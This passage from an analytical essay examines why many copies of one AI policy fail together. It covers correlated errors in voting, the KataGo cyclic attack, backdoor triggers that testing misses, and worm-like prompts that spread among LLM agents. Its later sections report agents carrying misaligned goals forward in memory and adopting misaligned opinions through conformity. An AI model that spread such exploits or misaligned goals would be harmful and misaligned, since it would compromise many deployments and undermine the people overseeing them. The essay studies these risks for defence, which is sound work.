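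A low effective number doesn't always mean that a majority vote will fail. For example, two policies can each err 20 percent of the time but spread their errors differently. Policy A errs with probability 0.4 in half of all contexts and never in the rest. Policy B errs with probability 0.6 in a fifth of contexts and 0.1 in the rest. Both have a correlation of 0.25, so a group of either has an effective number of at most four. But most copies of A are likely to be right in every context, so the majority of a very large group is almost always right. The majority of a very large group of B is wrong in a fifth of contexts, which is the same error rate as a single copy. *Odds Law* proves in general that as the group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance of a context in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

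This is why asking the same model again often achieves little. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models cast votes on behalf of individual people. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 percent of people, and Llama did so for 84 to 90 percent. For the group that the models represented worst, five runs produced no measurable improvement over one. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on questions about legal documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave twelve identical answers to each of 30 questions, so voting among those answers could not change the outcome. Across four models, voting over three identical requests changed accuracy by at most about 0.4 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it.

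### Correlation measured between copies

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured ρ directly in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They wanted to know whether language models could replace human traders in a prediction market, where people bet on answers and the price is supposed to combine what they know. This works best when the traders' errors are independent.

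Models from four families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, first answered questions individually, so they could not have copied one another. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each offered one true and one false answer. The errors of two instances of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The average for two different models was 0.40. By the formula, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones if they run the same model, and 2.2 at the correlation found between different models.

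Begin and colleagues then ran markets in which ten instances of Llama each began with 100 dollars and traded for three rounds on each question. The market picked the true answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single instance working alone, a difference within the margin of error. All ten agents were right or wrong together far more often than independent traders would have been. Adding traders didn't help. With 5 to 40 agents, accuracy stayed between 66.0 and 69.6 percent, and the effective number of agents stayed between 1.41 and 1.48.

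Much of the correlation came from preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers raters prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after one such method, direct preference optimization.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
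| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

Their explanation is that preference training concentrates a model's probability on the answers that raters favour, so separate draws land on the same answer more often. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, it moves θ(x) towards 0 or 1. The Princeton result probably overstates the effect, because that model was close to guessing before the training, and guesses are nearly independent. A Llama model with only pre-training already had a correlation of 0.36, so preference training seems to strengthen an existing similarity. It also made every model more accurate, so a developer who skipped it to keep the copies independent would have had less accurate copies.

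Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little change in accuracy, but ten agents were still worth only 1.7 independent ones. At 1.5, the correlation dropped to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 61.9 percent. The agents then differed partly because each was making random mistakes of its own.

In markets of ten agents, giving each agent a different temperature lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.45 but reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Giving each a different role, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Mixing Llama with a second model, Qwen, produced the lowest correlation, 0.40.

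Other work gives reason to doubt that roles would help as much elsewhere. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that giving different reasoning strategies to instances of one model did not help when they voted on competition mathematics. Nogueira and colleagues tried three variations of their prompts, including one that asked for unconventional solutions, and the programs' failures overlapped about as much as before.

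The 0.68 figure does not apply to all copies. It comes from models far smaller than today's leading systems, and only the preference-training comparison included one as large as 70 billion parameters. With two possible answers, any two agents that are both wrong must agree, whereas boats choosing among four inlets could make different mistakes. Questions about popular misconceptions may also raise the correlation, since the same misconceptions probably appeared in all the models' training data.

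### Shared errors across different models

The correlation of 0.40 between different models suggests that replacing some of the copies with different models would remove only part of the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied this on a much larger scale using two public collections of multiple-choice results. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly.

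In one collection of 349 models, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 12.7 percent. In a second collection of 71 models, the figure was 60 percent, when random choice would give a third. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If that trend holds, replacing a weak model with a strong one will reduce errors, but the remaining errors will be harder to catch by consulting another strong model.

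*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote among all fifteen was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Shared errors were only part of the cause, because the vote also gave the weakest models the same weight as the best.

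Using random choice as the baseline overstates how much models share failures, because many questions have one wrong option that looks right, and even unrelated models would tend to choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options were. Its score for shared failure is 0 when two models agree on wrong answers as often as these estimates predict, and 1 when they agree as much as possible.

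Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of responses through a compression program. If two texts compress much better together than separately, they share patterns. Tieman and Markou removed the part of this effect that came only from how often each character appeared, and used the rest to judge how differently two models generate text. They call this difference *generative-process diversity*.

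Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared fewer errors across ten unrelated benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship is weak but consistent. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, though clearly different from zero on only four individually. The average score for shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most alike pairs to 0.086 for the least alike. Sorting the pairs by how much their responses differed in meaning made almost no difference, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two ends, so two models can say quite different things and still fail on the same questions.

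Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than the baseline predicted. Tieman and Markou compared models only in pairs and have not yet tested whether a group of models chosen for their differences would be more reliable.

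## How an adversary finds a weakness that every copy has

The failure rates discussed so far apply when the policy encounters contexts by chance, but an adversary can choose the contexts. If θ(x) is the probability that the policy fails in context x, a tester who samples ordinary situations estimates the average, E[θ(x)]. An adversary looks for the largest value of θ(x) among the contexts it can bring about, and that value can be 1 even when the average is tiny.

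Suppose the boats' policy always fails in one context in a million and never in the others. A boat that makes a thousand decisions a day meets a bad context about once in three years. An opponent who tries contexts at random in a simulator has a 63 percent chance of finding one within a million tries, and a 95 percent chance within three million. A search that learns from near misses usually needs far fewer tries. If the opponent can then recreate that context at sea, they can make the boats fail whenever they want.

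The research group FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that a moderately resourced adversary could probably exploit every machine-learning system then doing a non-trivial task. FAR.AI knew of none that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Major operating systems almost certainly have serious flaws too, but most attackers can't find one, whereas exploiting a machine-learning system was often easy.

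### What the search needs

The adversary first needs something to experiment on. FAR.AI's essay distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the adversary has the system's weights and code. With gray-box access, it can give the system inputs and see the outputs. With black-box access, it has only a general idea of how the system works. An opponent who captures one boat may get white-box access to the policy on all hundred. Without a copy, the opponent can practise on a similar model, such as a public one that the boats' developer started from, and hope that the exploit works on the boats too.

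The adversary also needs many trials. A human captain would grow suspicious after the third dummy vessel, but the adversary can reset a captured policy to the same state after every attempt. It can also copy the policy and run thousands of trials at once, so easy copying helps the adversary as well as the owner.

Finally, the adversary has to be able to tell when an attack has worked. This is easy when a boat turns away from an open inlet, but harder when the failure is a slightly worse decision whose effects appear days later. Signs of partial success also help the adversary decide what to try next.

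An adversary needs to search for an exploit only once if all its targets run the same policy. Let C be the effort of finding an exploit and c the effort of delivering it to one target. Attacking M copies of one policy takes C + Mc, while attacking M unrelated policies takes M(C + c), because each needs its own search. If a search takes a thousand days of computing, that works out to ten days per target against a hundred copies and a thousand days per target against a hundred unrelated policies.

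### Predicting the copies from outside

Each copy predicts the others by running their shared policy on a guess at what each has observed, then chooses a matching action. An adversary who has the policy can predict the copies in the same way and use the predictions to choose what to show them.

The adversary still doesn't know each copy's context. A captured boat may reveal the instructions that all the boats share, but not what another boat's camera has recorded since that boat left harbour. But the adversary does know which vessels are dummies, which the boats don't know. It can also look for an exploit that works in most of the contexts it considers likely, so it needn't know exactly which one a boat is in.

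The opponent also can't see the copies' private random draws, so it can calculate only the probability of each action. Hiding the draws protects a single boat better than it protects the fleet. Suppose a dummy makes each boat choose between the northern inlet and the next one with equal probability. The opponent can't tell where any particular boat will go, but the chance that sixty or more end up at the same inlet is only about 6 percent. The dummy therefore splits the fleet, just as fooling half the boats would.

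### The attack on KataGo

The best-studied example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, plays at a superhuman level. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game could continue. The number of *visits* per move measures how much it searches.

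Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They had gray-box access, and their program could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against a strong opponent, so they trained it first against older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it started winning.

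A self-play program normally searches ahead as if its opponent chose moves the way it does. Wang and colleagues' adversary instead exploited KataGo's predictability directly, by taking KataGo's likely replies from KataGo's own network. One version of this method ignored KataGo's search, which took less computation, and another simulated the search in full. Against a KataGo limited to eight visits, their first adversary won 15 percent of games when it ignored the search and 88 percent when it simulated it.

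That first adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13 percent of the computing that went into training KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from making such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next thousand games.

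They repeated the attack on the patched program, this time using about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute, and found a deeper flaw. The new adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary then surrounds in turn. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its network typically gives it a better than 99 percent chance of winning for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This *cyclic attack* also worked on KataGo without the passing rule:

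| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. More search makes the attack less reliable, but at 10 million visits KataGo would need over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and few users would wait that long.

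The adversary plays Go badly, and human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only by steering it into positions that KataGo misjudges. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either flaw before. People had learned very little from years of ordinary use about how the program would fare against someone searching for its weaknesses.

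### From one program to its copies and relatives

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games and then carried it out without a computer's help. According to the project's page *Human games*, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on a public Go server against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection to the researchers. Pelrine needed no access to that copy because the flaw was in the program itself.

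Knowing an exploit can help a player more than having the best human skill. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, which would make a human professional almost unbeatable. When the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, he was given a head start of two stones (Kang 2026, in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*).

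The attack transferred less easily to other programs. With no further training, Wang and colleagues' adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It was still predicting KataGo's moves, but these programs played different ones. Even these few wins are surprising, because the adversary loses to amateurs. Pelrine, who could adapt, won six of nine games against Leela Zero, and other people used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo and two more programs.

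The programs therefore shared the weakness much more than the low win rates suggest. The attack failed to transfer mostly because the adversary's detailed model of its opponent didn't fit the other programs. That model remains correct against an exact copy, so the attacker doesn't have to adapt anything. But even versions of the same program can differ. The adversary trained against the latest KataGo also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one.

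In self-play, a player that overlooks the danger to its ring faces a copy that overlooks the opportunity, which probably helps to explain why the flaw survived. KataGo's developer, David Wu, wrote in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the project, that rings seldom arise in self-play, so the network has little data on them, and that what it learns about ordinary fights doesn't carry over well. He expected any one adversary to find one or two of the many resulting flaws and stop there, because it has little reason to look for more once it is winning. An adversary may therefore reveal only a small sample of the flaws the copies share.

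### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

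In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continuing training on cyclic positions. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

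New adversaries beat all three:

| Defence | Attack | Visits by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Training on cyclic positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
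| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from a fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack exploits a different flaw. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same whichever version of the rule was in force. The network had apparently never learned to account for the rule here, because the rule hardly ever matters in ordinary play.

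The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack. The fresh adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. Defending against any fixed attack also took relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. But the attacker needs only one variant that the defender hasn't covered, and small changes in the ring's size or in the stones inside it fooled the program again. People find all these variants about equally easy to handle.

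*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) similarly reports that attacks on language models succeeded far more often when they adapted to the model than when they were fixed. A system that withstands every known exploit may therefore still be vulnerable to an adversary who can practise on a copy.

In August 2026 the KataGo project began moving its main training run to transformer networks, which are stronger than all its earlier ones. It is not yet known whether they resist cyclic attacks. The new architecture alone is unlikely to protect them, because the vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained had the same weakness. Their playing strength is also little evidence of resistance, since the original KataGo was strong but still vulnerable.

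### Counting the attacks a group can withstand

Exact copies share every flaw, while Go programs from different developers share only some. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, introduced *Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (SAR), a measure of how far a group of models shares its flaws. It counts the distinct attacks an adversary needs to compromise a chosen share of the group. An ordinary attack success rate tests each model separately, and a transfer rate measures how many models a single attack compromises.

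Take a pool of M deterministic models and an input that the adversary may alter within set limits. For each altered input x′, let C(x′) be the set of models that respond unsafely. Then

SAR₁₋δ = (1/M) × min{ |V| : |⋃ C(x′)| ≥ (1 − δ)M }

Here V is a set of permitted attacks, |V| is the number of attacks in it, and 1 − δ is the share of the pool that the adversary wants to compromise. The union ⋃ runs over the attacks in V, so a model counts as compromised if at least one of them breaks it. If no set of attacks reaches the target share, the score is 1.

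For example, suppose a pool has four models and only three attacks work. The first breaks models 1 and 2, the second breaks models 2 and 3, and the third breaks model 4. One attack can compromise half the pool, so the score for that target is 1/4. Compromising three models takes two attacks, for a score of 2/4, and compromising all four takes three, for a score of 3/4.

Suppose all M models are identical and receive the same input. They all give the same output, so C(x′) contains either every model or none. If any attack works, it alone compromises the whole pool, and the score is 1/M for every target share. This is the lowest possible score, because an adversary always needs at least one attack. If no attack works, the score is 1.

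A hundred identical boats would therefore score 0.01 if an opponent can fool any of them. This assumes that they all see the same thing and choose deterministically. When their contexts differ, a dummy that fools a boat in fog may not fool one in clear water, so the opponent may need several deceptions to fool the whole fleet. The score also depends on the size of the pool. Ten identical boats would score 0.1, although one attack would fool them all in either case, so the number of attacks is often easier to interpret than the score.

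Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used SAR to study *distillation*, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. They took 20 varied programs that recognize handwritten digits and trained them all on labels from one teacher model. Afterwards, an adversary needed substantially fewer attacks to compromise 85 percent of the pool. Attacks on individual programs succeeded about as often as before, so testing each program on its own would have missed the change.

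They then tested two pools of language models, one with eight models from five developers and one with six models, five of them from the Qwen family. They counted how many distinct attacks it took to make the models comply with a harmful request. They repeated the count after training the models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and again after further training on outputs from a version of Claude Opus.

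| Mean number of attacks needed to compromise | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Four of the eight | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| All six models | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Three of the six | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

These models had different origins but still moved towards the result for identical copies, which is always one. Of the two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 had the larger effect on the pool of eight models, and Claude Opus had the larger effect on the pool of six.

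The counts are estimates, and the true numbers may be lower. Finding the smallest set of attacks is impractical for large problems, so the researchers used a greedy method. It looks for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside and repeats the search on the rest. Even if every step found the best attack, the total for eight models could in principle be about three times the minimum. The search may also miss attacks, and both errors make a pool look safer than it is.

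The comparison before and after distillation is harder to interpret. When the search failed to reach its target for a request, the method counted one attack for every model in the pool. The average can therefore fall because individual models became easier to break, even if they share no more flaws than before. That is probably not the whole explanation, because in another pool of ten small models, SAR at 85 percent coverage fell by 15 percent while the average robustness of individual models fell by only 5.3 percent. Other attack methods showed the same trend.

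### Weaknesses planted in training

All these searches look for flaws that training left by accident. Someone who can tamper with the training can instead plant a flaw, which security researchers call a backdoor. The policy then behaves normally until a *hidden trigger*, such as a particular phrase or visual pattern, appears in its context. When the trigger appears, the policy does what the attacker chose in advance. A dishonest employee could plant a backdoor, and so could a supplier of training data or the publisher of a model that other developers build on.

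Ordinary testing is very unlikely to reveal the trigger. If the trigger is one of a trillion equally likely patterns, a million random tests have a one-in-a-million chance of including it. When the tests miss it, the measured failure rate is the same as for a clean policy. The attacker doesn't need to capture a copy or run a long series of trials, because it already knows which input works and what the policy will do.

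Copying a policy reproduces any hidden trigger exactly, because the trigger's effect is stored in the weights. An enemy who wanted to corrupt a hundred human captains would have to approach each of them, and any of them might refuse or report the attempt. But tampering with a policy before its owner copies it onto a hundred boats corrupts all of them at once. Inspecting a second boat's weights would reveal nothing new, because they are identical to the first's.

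Related models might inherit a trigger too. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite earlier research in which distillation passed on traits that were not visible in the training data. They didn't test hidden triggers, so it is only possible that triggers spread this way. Even with exact copies, an opponent who had planted a visual trigger would have to get the pattern in front of enough of the boats' cameras.

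## How one flaw or exploit reaches many copies

A hidden trigger or a newly found exploit does no harm until it appears in some copy's context. Getting it there is a separate step from finding it, and often determines how much damage a shared weakness does. If an exploit reaches a fraction r of the copies and works on a fraction s of those, then a fraction r × s of all copies fail. Running the same policy in every copy pushes s towards 0 or 1, but r depends on the copies' links to the outside world and to one another.

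The opponent on the coast has four ways to reach the hundred boats. They can anchor a dummy vessel in front of each boat in turn. They can send one boat a false report, worded so that each boat that receives it passes it on. Before the fleet sails, they can tamper with the chart update that every boat loads in harbour. They can move a shore light that every boat steers by. With the radios jammed, the boats can't pass on reports and no update can arrive at sea, but the dummy vessels and the light still work.

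### Attacking each copy in turn

The simplest way to exploit many copies is to repeat the same attack. A copy with a fixed policy doesn't learn from its own losses or those of other copies, which is why Pelrine could keep beating the same KataGo bot with one strategy.

The opponent's effort grows in proportion to the number of targets, and each repetition gives the defender another chance to notice. Suppose each dummy has a 5 percent chance of arousing suspicion, and one warning ends the campaign. The campaign then lasts twenty boats on average, and the opponent has about a 5 percent chance of fooling sixty boats before anyone notices. Sameness helps the defender here, because one correction repairs every copy that receives it. In the jammed fleet, though, a boat that recognizes a dummy can't warn the others, so the opponent can move on to the next boat.

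### Programs that spread themselves

An adversary avoids most of the work of delivering an exploit if each compromised copy attacks others. If one delivery takes an hour, reaching a hundred copies one at a time takes a hundred hours. But if every compromised copy can reach one more each hour, the number doubles hourly, and all hundred are compromised within seven hours. A million copies would take twenty hours.

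In 2003 Geer, Bruce Schneier and other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, which argued that software monocultures are dangerous and that Microsoft was the largest creator of them. Geer and Aucsmith then debated the paper in *Monoculture* (2003). Geer described two kinds of serious risk. One is an attack on something unique and essential, such as an airport's approach radar, which its owners can protect by paying for layers of defence and for spares. The other is cascade failure, in which each victim becomes an attacker. Geer argued that cascades spread most easily when all machines are exactly alike, because the attacking program has no decisions to make and only has to find machines it hasn't attacked yet. Geer thought the only answer was to run different platforms.

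The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, showed how fast a cascade can spread. It appeared just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. At the initial pace, one infected machine would become 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. The worm slowed only because its traffic clogged the networks it was using.

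*Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a fuller account by the same researchers, reports at least 75,000 infected machines. The worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so each infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to wait for replies, and the number of machines it infected took 37 minutes to double, although it eventually infected more than Slammer did. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic led to cancelled flights and knocked out cash machines and some emergency-call terminals.

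Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public, so the Slammer worm infected machines whose owners hadn't installed the patch. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which eased the congestion, but Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could respond that quickly.

The copies of the worm were identical and didn't communicate, but they had to search different parts of the internet. Each copy generated its list of targets from the number of milliseconds since its machine had started, and this small difference in context was enough to spread them out. Because of programming mistakes that all the copies shared, any single copy could reach only some of the internet's addresses, but copies with different starting numbers covered the rest.

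In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Schneier revisited the argument and found three flaws in it. One is that computers with the same software are much less alike than genetically identical potatoes, because they have different firewalls, settings, patches and antivirus programs. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million machines out of more than a billion it might have reached. Even crops don't always fail completely. In 1970, more than 70 percent of American farmers grew the same variety of corn, and a blight to which it was vulnerable destroyed a little over 15 percent of North America's corn (Rosenzweig, *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, 2021).

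This reply only partly applies to AI copies. Exact copies have the same weights, so an exploit that depends only on the weights works on all of them. But copies can have different instructions, tools and filters on what they read. Two boats with the same policy can differ in vulnerability, as Schneier's computers do, if one of them never sees the dummy or has been instructed to distrust anchored vessels.

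### A shared update

A supplier that updates every copy at once can break them all with one faulty update. The security company CrowdStrike did this by accident on 19 July 2024, when it sent a new configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon sensor, a program that watches for attacks. The sensor expected 20 input fields, but the file supplied 21. The mismatch made the sensor read memory it shouldn't have, which crashed Windows. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking software had let the file through.

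According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Machines that were offline during that time were unaffected, as were all Mac and Linux machines. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That is over a hundred times Slammer's known total, but less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The effects were broad despite that small percentage because many organizations that run critical services used CrowdStrike.

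CrowdStrike withdrew the file in little more than an hour, which protected machines that came online later but didn't revive those that had already crashed. Technicians at first had to repair these by hand, and recovery took ten days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 percent of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation.

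CrowdStrike stated that the outage was not a cyberattack, and its analysis, which an outside review confirmed, found that an attacker could not have exploited the bug. The incident is therefore evidence of how far a shared update can spread a fault, but not much evidence of how easily an attacker could plant one.

Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It now also releases configuration files in stages, starting with a small group of machines. A staged release limits how many machines a fault reaches before the supplier has had time to notice it. AI developers can introduce new weights in the same way, but copies can't predict one another as well while some run the old policy and others the new one. Staging also offers little protection against a hidden trigger, because the first copies to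 be updated will behave normally unless the trigger happens to appear.

Using several suppliers would limit the damage from any one update, but Aucsmith, who worked on security at Microsoft, objected that organizations standardize because it makes equipment cheaper to buy, run and maintain. With several platforms, they would also have to develop their own applications separately for each one. He pointed out that although a single design defect could ground an airline's whole fleet, airlines don't guard against this by flying as many types of aircraft as possible. He also noted that living things have varied defences but share much of their basic chemistry, and thought computers could likewise combine varied defences with standard interfaces.

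Schneier's second objection makes a similar point about cost, that a single operating system locked down by experts is much safer than two run by people who know each less well. Rosenzweig accepts reliance on a single system for most organizations, but for the government systems behind national defence he thinks the danger of a single point of failure outweighs the savings.

The cost argument is probably stronger for AI than for office software, because training a second leading model costs so much more than copying the first. Aucsmith's airline comparison is less useful, because an airline that learns of a defect can ground its aircraft until engineers fix it, while boats mid-mission have to continue with the policy they have. Airlines also don't normally face an opponent who is searching for the defect.

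Schneier also objects that two varieties are little better than one. South America's potatoes are resilient because there are hundreds of varieties, but a company can't run hundreds of operating systems. The prediction-market measurements by Begin and colleagues suggest that adding a second variety does little for language models too, since even different models made many of the same errors.

Schneier added that a mixed network may even be less secure, because an attacker can get in through its weakest component. That argument holds where one breach opens the whole network, but it doesn't apply well to the boats, since an opponent who fools one boat hasn't gained control of the other ninety-nine.

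### Messages that pass between AI agents

Language models receive instructions and data through the same context, so a message can act as a worm if an agent reads it, follows its instructions and passes it on. Lee and Tiwari (2024) described an early version of this attack, in which malicious prompts replicate themselves across connected agents.

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents with different names and personalities but the same weights, those of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that can read text and images. In each round the agents chatted in random pairs, and one member of each pair sent the other an image from its memory. The researchers placed a single image, altered to make the model misbehave, in one agent's memory. Within 27 to 31 rounds the image had spread to almost all of the million agents, and they were behaving harmfully.

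Their model of the spread resembles models of infectious disease. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier infects its partner when it is the sender, and γ the chance that a carrier recovers in any round, for example because newer images push the harmful one out of its memory. Then

c(t+1) = (1 − γ) c(t) + β c(t) [1 − c(t)] / 2

The 2 appears because only half of the agents send an image in each round. A carrier stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average and sends an image in half of them, so while carriers are rare it infects β/(2γ) others. If this number is greater than 1, the infection grows until the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. If it is 1 or less, the infection dies out. With β at 0.4 and γ at 0.1, half the agents end up as carriers, and doubling γ to 0.2 ends the outbreak.

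A larger population gives little protection. Gu and colleagues calculated that if every transmission succeeds and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. They left open how to build a practical defence that keeps β/2γ at or below 1.

In this simulation, the agents' memory stored each image automatically, so no agent had to be willing to keep it or pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder kind of spread, in which an agent has to persuade others to adopt an idea and pass it on. The researchers used a language model to vary the persuasive messages over many generations and kept the ones that spread best. In one test, six agents worked on a shared coding project, with one infected at the start. In another, agents in a chain met briefly in pairs, then lost their context and kept only their files.

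Their rule of thumb for growth follows the same logic as the 2024 model. If each meeting passes on the idea with probability p, the idea tends to spread exponentially when each agent meets more than 1/p others. If p is 20 percent, that means more than five others.

In practice the spread was fragile. Harmless ideas, such as a deep love of whales, took hold in most models. The idea that AIs should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not at all among those running GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. Because susceptibility depended so much on the model, the copies in a team are likely to be either all susceptible to a particular idea or all resistant to it.

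Messages also weakened as they passed through more agents. When the first agent in the coding project could contact only one teammate, the idea seldom spread beyond that teammate. In the chain, agents changed the content as they retold it. One message about American dominance gradually turned into a remark about the processors and operating system the agents ran on. The messages that survived best included an instruction for each agent to copy at least part of the text word for word.

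Papadopoulos and colleagues judged the risk real but currently limited. They found that a brief warning in the agents' instructions made the agents almost immune. A developer can give the same warning to every copy, so a monoculture is easy to protect in this respect.

Other experiments suggest that the problem is harder to remove once it is established. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which agents wrote misaligned goals into their memory and later agents inherited them. The goals persisted through 100 unrelated sessions and passed to more capable successors. An AI auditor reduced the spread from 71 to 34 percent. Removing the memory reduced it to 11 percent, and in the remaining cases the goals spread through ordinary files.

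*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 agents that gave aligned answers when questioned alone. The researchers added some stubborn agents that held a misaligned opinion, then removed them. The regular agents could keep that opinion afterward because each was conforming to the others. Removing a compromised copy may therefore not correct the copies it has already influenced.

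### A shared environment

Copies can also go wrong together because they all read the same thing. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation separates problems that agents pass to one another from those that spread through a shared environment, such as a company's code repository or a popular website. If something in that environment leads one copy astray, it may do the same to every copy that works there, even if they never contact one another. For example, a hidden trigger in a shared repository could reach thousands of agents.

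Anderson is mainly concerned with models that behave well in most contexts and badly in a few. If many copies enter one of the bad contexts together, they can all behave badly at once without a plan or a hidden goal that they pursue everywhere. Evidence that a model has no such goal might therefore reassure developers more than it should. Anderson considers this kind of failure less dangerous than deliberate plotting between copies, but thinks developers underestimate it.

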